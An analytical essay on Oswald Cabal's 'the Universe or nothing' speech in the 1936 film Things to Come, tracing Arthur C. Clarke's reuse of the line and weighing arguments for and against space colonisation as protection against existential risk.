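Oswald Cabal's argument at most hints at extinction. He has just called death the individual's rest and said that humanity can have no rest or ending, which may suggest that rest would mean death for humanity. He also mentions what other animals "have done", and many of those species no longer exist. But he names no threat, such as an asteroid, a dying sun or a new plague, that would make staying on Earth fatal. His grandfather, John Cabal, did argue from survival, saying in 1940 that if we do not end war, "war will end us". By 2036 war is over, so Oswald has to give a different kind of reason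 for going on.

"Nothingness" could also mean another dark age. This reading would suit the film as a whole, since a mob is attacking a machine in a city that barbarism has already destroyed once, and Theotocopulos might bring such an age about. But the closing lines compare humans with animals, and Cabal doesn't mention the Boss or the ruins.

### Whether these are the only choices

On this reading, Cabal thinks that people must either expand without limit or live lives that amount to nothing, and that nobody could want the second. Passworthy could object that he asked for happiness and rest, not an animal's life, and that a settled society could have both along with friendship, art, children and science. It could also send instruments, and occasionally people, to the planets without making endless conquest the purpose of the species.

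The film gives a strong reason to think that such lives matter. Its early scenes show a child dead in the rubble of Everytown, and they work only if viewers feel that the bombers destroyed something of great value, even though nobody in 1940 had been to the moon. If life on Earth counts for nothing until humanity reaches the stars, then John Cabal had little reason to end the war, and Wings Over the World's rebuilding of civilisation was worthwhile only because it made space travel possible. Nor does it follow that animals' lives are worthless because they are small. Oswald Cabal goes from saying that we would matter "no more than" other animals to saying that we would not matter at all, and he gives no argument for the second claim.

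His case is harder to dismiss if it claims only that people who have solved their urgent problems may still need difficult things to do. The book's second Council feared idleness so much that it invented work, and exploring space would at least be real work. But this is a reason to offer a hard project to those who want one, which is compatible with Passworthy's wish for a quiet life.

The crowd also has no good claim to stop two adults from taking a risk they have chosen, and a world at rest that kept would-be explorers at home by force would be less peaceful than Theotocopulos suggests. He could reply that Catherine's consent is complicated, because she is eighteen and has grown up in a society led by her father, with the gun as its great public project. In Euripides' version of the story, Iphigenia also consents in the end, agreeing to die for Greece.

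The volunteers may do as they like with their own lives, but the gun belongs to everyone. Building it must have taken an immense amount of common labour, and firing it with an angry crowd nearby endangers people who never agreed to take part. According to the synopsis at Turner Classic Movies, the rebels call it a symbol of Oswald's "scientific tyranny". They may be wrong, but the film shows no vote or assembly where they could have made their case before they marched.

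Hanley considers Cabal an "incipient tyrant" and compares the ending with the start of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, which appeared in English in 1924. In the novel, a totalitarian state is building a spaceship to bring reason to other planets, and will force their inhabitants to be happy if they refuse. The two scenes are similar, although Hanley doubts that Wells had read the book, and Cabal says nothing about ruling anyone in space. His offence is against people on Earth, because he speaks for "Man" while a good part of Everytown is outside demanding the opposite, and he asks Passworthy to choose only after the capsule has gone.

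## How the speech is used in arguments about humanity's future

Fourteen years after the film, Arthur C. Clarke repeated Cabal's choice in *Interplanetary Flight* (1950), a book about rocket engineering. In the last chapter, Clarke asks why anyone should go into space. He writes that there is no way back into the past, and "the choice, as Wells once said, is the Universe – or nothing". People may long to rest like the Lotus Eaters, whose fruit makes Odysseus's sailors forget about going home, but Clarke thinks this wish "merges imperceptibly into death". He writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenge of space, "the story of our race will be drawing to its close".

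Clarke doesn't name the film, but his wording and his attack on rest almost certainly come from it. This is the clearest documented use of the speech in an argument about humanity's future.

### What Clarke changed

Wells wrote the line for Oswald Cabal, and he gave Raymond Passworthy some fair objections to it. Clarke leaves out both characters and presents the line as Wells's opinion. Wells may have agreed with Cabal, but the line alone doesn't prove that he did.

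Clarke also changes what the choice is about. Cabal's "nothingness" most likely means a life too small to matter, while Clarke is talking about the end of the human story. He argues that exploration and creativity go together in a culture, since Columbus lived in the age of Leonardo, and Raleigh in the age of Shakespeare and Galileo. Now that people have explored the whole Earth, he expects civilisation to lose momentum and then either decay quietly or tear itself apart. He calls space travel necessary to escape this, but not sufficient.

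Two sets of famous contemporaries are weak evidence for a law of history. Even if the law held, a culture could stop producing people like Leonardo without going extinct. Clarke treats a loss of energy as the end of humanity, much as Cabal treats small lives as worthless.

Wells had linked space travel with survival in *The War of the Worlds*. At the end of the novel, the narrator wonders whether people might move to other planets when the sun dies, as the historian Stephen Buono recounts in *Imagination*, a chapter of his history of American space policy. So Clarke's reading has some basis in Wells's work, though very little in the speech he borrowed from.

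Clarke also admits a danger that Cabal never mentions. Just before he invokes Wells, he recalls the bomber that flew to Hiroshima and reports half-serious American talk of military bases on the Moon. He says that going into space might bring "the final catastrophe that haunts our generation", so people could choose the universe and still end up with nothing.

### Peace first, or space first

Clarke had been more hopeful, and more patient, a few years earlier. In October 1946 he gave a lecture called "The Challenge of the Spaceship" to the British Interplanetary Society, which had once mocked Wells's space gun in its journal. More than five hundred German V-2 rockets had hit London late in the war, so his audience knew what rockets could do. Buono's next chapter, *Interplanetary Men*, quotes Clarke's hope that exploration would turn people's minds "away from their present tribal squabbles".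 Clarke suggested the rocket might even be "the safety-valve" civilisation needed. He used almost the same words about tribal conflicts in the 1950 book.

In the film, the airmen abolish war and build the World State long before anyone builds a moon gun. Clarke hoped that space travel would come first and help to bring peace. His colleague Val Cleaver told the Society in 1947 that exploration could be a "substitute for the stimulus of war", but he also thought that only a federation of states, perhaps a world government, could pay for it. If so, nations would have to unite before they could explore, and exploration could not be what united them. Clarke's calculations in *Interplanetary Flight* support Cleaver's view of the cost. A chemical rocket that flew to Mars, landed and returned in a single operation would need a starting mass about 7,300 times its final mass. Even with refuelling in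 orbit, Clarke wrote, "a flourishing world-state could not afford it very often".

Sputnik, the first satellite, did little to promote the idea of spaceflight as a safety valve. Clarke regretted that so many people saw its launch in 1957 as a sign of Soviet military strength.

In 1946 Clarke had also been willing to delay space travel. R. L. Farnsworth, president of the US Rocket Society, wanted the whole Moon to become an American possession, which Clarke called "sixteenth-century buccaneering". Clarke said that if people meant to take imperialism to other worlds, every space enthusiast had a duty to "hamper and delay" interplanetary travel, and humanity might have to stay at home for a few more centuries. This is hard to reconcile with a choice between the universe and nothing, because it assumes a third option, that humanity can safely wait for centuries.

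### Who quotes Wells

Space advocates who repeat the line tend to get it from Clarke. In 2017 the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams reprinted his paragraph as *A Thought for the Weekend*. One reader replied, "Absolute truth." Another objected that most people care more about their families and friends and wouldn't miss space exploration if it stopped. This reader added that Clarke had used the Lotus Eaters passage again in *The Promise of Space* (1968). A third thought people now justify the same drive as a way to avoid a cosmic catastrophe.

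That newer justification belongs to the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The subject matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Cabal's line would fit well in their books, but direct quotations of it in longtermist writing are hard to find.

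Writers on humanity's future do mention Wells, but they quote other words of his. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, who defends space settlement partly as insurance against extinction, lists Wells among thinkers with a "cosmic vision of humanity". His *We the Living* (2026) opens with a passage from *The Outline of History* in which Wells writes that man has so far lived "in a slum". A history of existential risk studies in *An Anthology of Global Risk* takes its epigraph from Wells's essay "The Extinction of Man", in which he complains that reviewers will call his theme impossible. Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) doesn't mention Wells. Moynihan credits the Russian thinkers Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with realising, in the 1890s, that humanity would have to leave the Earth to survive in the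 long term.

There is better evidence that Wells's early novels influenced this tradition. Buono says that Tsiolkovsky and the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun all read them. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a survey of scientific work on the far future, *The Time Machine* helped inspire the physicist J. D. Bernal, who inspired Freeman Dyson. Moynihan dates the main ideas of Bernal and his fellow scientist J. B. S. Haldane about extinction and space colonies to around 1930, so the speech can't have been their source, because the film came out in 1936.

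Other similarities may be coincidental. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), describes a "wonderful and vast future" that humanity could lose. He sounds a little like Cabal, but this vision makes him want to think more carefully about present risks, while Cabal takes it as a reason to press on whatever the risks.

The second half of the definition of existential risk, the loss of potential, matches the speech more closely. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, imagines that people stay on Earth while friendly aliens settle the galaxy around them. Humanity might survive in "a kind of zoo or preserve". He says this would still count as an existential catastrophe in the classification of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, because humanity would never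 realise its creative potential. This is very nearly what Cabal means by nothingness, and Passworthy's objection applies to it too.

### The survival argument

The argument that humanity should settle other worlds to survive is stronger than the one Cabal makes. Every year there is some chance that an asteroid, a huge eruption, a pandemic or a war will kill everyone on Earth. Even a small chance adds up over time, so people who live on only one planet will eventually die out. Self-sufficient settlements on several worlds would be unlikely to perish in the same disaster.

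Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a hundred million per year. At that rate, humanity's chance of escaping such an asteroid for a billion years would be only about one in 22,000, which is a good reason to spread beyond Earth for anyone who wants humanity to last that long. But the chance of such an impact in the next hundred years would be one in a million. Asteroids are therefore a reason to leave in the next several million years, but hardly an urgent one.

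Human-made dangers could be a reason to settle space quickly, since people already have weapons that could devastate the planet. But a settlement protects humanity only once it can survive without Earth. The science writer Adam Becker raises this objection in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that if an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago were coming, staying on Earth would be safer than moving to a Mars base of the kind Elon Musk wants. The impact would probably kill everyone on Earth, but everyone on Mars would certainly die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković (2026) replies in *The penalty of Adams* that this dependence would be temporary and would end sooner if it began sooner.

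Becker is right about an early base, and Ćirković may be right about a mature one, but nobody knows how many decades or centuries lie between them. In the meantime, shelters and food stores on Earth might save more people for the same money. Ćirković accepts that these would help but thinks many such measures would work better in space.

Critics also ask whom a settlement would save. The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues point out that if a disaster destroyed civilisation on Earth, the people who stayed there would be dead even if the species continued on Mars. Ćirković thinks the question is as absurd as asking which humanity the campaign against smallpox would save. The comparison doesn't quite work, because wiping out smallpox protected people who would otherwise have caught it, while a colony on Mars would do nothing for most of the people killed on Earth. His better reply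 is that if a disaster left survivors, an advanced colony could help them rebuild.

Cabal and Passworthy talk past each other in the same way beside the telescope, where Passworthy asks about particular people and Cabal answers about the species. The survival of the species matters, but it is little comfort to someone asking Passworthy's question.

### New dangers in space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that settling space could make extinction more likely. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) criticises what he calls space expansionism, which he defines in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* as the view that humans can and should go into space, and that doing so will greatly benefit humanity. Crawford's review of *Dark Skies* (2022) explains that Deudney still supports space science, satellites that monitor arms control and the environment, and defences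 against asteroids. His main targets are military expansion and "habitat" expansion, which covers colonies, mining and very large structures in space.

Deudney fears that colonies would fight each other or the Earth. Technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth would protect us from a rare natural disaster, but it could also be used as a weapon to push one towards us. In the longer run, colonists might evolve into beings who have little in common with us and could wipe us out. He accepts the survival argument, writing that "in the very long term, humanity must leave the Earth to survive", but he wants humanity to give up colonies for at least the next several centuries.

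Deudney argues that a world government with no outside enemies has less reason to become a tyranny. Once there are large colonies in space, it is only one government among several and may have to arm itself. If he is right, Cabal's programme could eventually undo the main achievement of Wings Over the World, the abolition of war on Earth, by creating rivals to the world state.

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, broadly favours expansion into space, though he thinks that without some way to keep order between worlds, someone is more likely to aim an asteroid at the Earth in the next few centuries than a natural asteroid impact is to destroy civilisation. But he worries that the chance to gain a foothold in space may not last for centuries, and he thinks humanity would miss a great deal of discovery by staying at home.

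Crawford's remedy is a federal world government that includes the colonies from the start. Deudney considers a federation between planets impractical. Crawford replies that messages cross the solar system faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. This answers the objection well for voting and debate, but less well for enforcement, because a government can send a law to Mars in minutes but would need months to send anyone to enforce it.

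In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that space colonists would eventually split into many species with different bodies, beliefs and political traditions. No common authority could keep the peace between them, so they would live in constant fear and frequent war. Some might have weapons that could destroy whole galaxies.

Ćirković calls this the best of the arguments against colonisation, and he has a good reply to its most extreme claim. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy would release. It would also take tens of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of warning. He adds that armies would struggle to cross interstellar space, that defenders would have a huge advantage, and that raiders could more easily take resources from the billions of undefended stars.

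These points make interstellar plunder look unlikely, but they apply much less to conflict inside the solar system, where distances are short and one diverted asteroid would be enough for an attack. Ćirković also expects our distant descendants to lose the aggression humans inherited from their evolutionary past. They might, but this is a guess, and he admits they could still fight over goals and ideologies.

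Ćirković's political objection is harder to answer. People on Earth will probably become more diverse too, as they gain more freedom and learn to alter their own bodies. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument seems to justify suppressing it on Earth too. Ćirković finds this repugnant, and says that the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Wells's Air Dictatorship, with its campaign against religion, is a fictional example of such an attempt. Torres could reply that different peoples on one planet can share laws and courts, and that this becomes much harder between stars.

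### Whether it can wait

According to Ćirković, most sceptics want to delay settlement rather than ban it, and he asks how long the delay should be. Earth will always have problems, so waiting until people have solved them all means waiting for ever. He compares such sceptics to people who would leave climate change for richer generations to deal with.

The comparison is fair only if waiting loses a lot of value. Suppose a civilisation in space could last for a billion years, with every year worth the same. A delay of a thousand years would give up one millionth of the total. The asteroid estimate above adds about a one in 100,000 chance that an impact ends everything during the delay. The combined expected loss is roughly one part in 90,000. A thousand years of preparation would be worth the wait if it improved the odds of a good outcome by more than that.

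Human-made risks could change the answer. If people on Earth had a one per cent chance of destroying themselves each century, and colonies could remove that danger, the same delay would carry nearly a ten per cent chance of losing everything. But if Deudney is right, early colonies would add to the danger. So the dispute about timing depends mostly on whether settlement would make humanity safer over the next few centuries, and pointing out how large the future could be doesn't help settle it.

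Longtermists needn't share Cabal's urgency. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, disputes an assumption it calls Dichotomy, roughly that the long-term future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Cabal presents a similar choice. The paper argues instead that many outcomes lie in between, and that "values, institutions, and power distributions" fixed in the coming century could affect how good the future is for an extremely long time.

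On that view, longtermists have a reason to consider delaying large-scale settlement. The first settlers could spread the values and institutions they started with, and later generations on Earth might find these very hard to change. A delay would give people time to agree on who may claim other worlds and how colonies should govern themselves. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and a government strong enough to keep everyone on Earth might also be dangerous.

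*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) includes the prior question of whether we should expect the future to be good on balance. If most future lives would be miserable, spreading them across the galaxy would multiply the misery. Cabal never considers this, and he doesn't say what living among the stars would be like.
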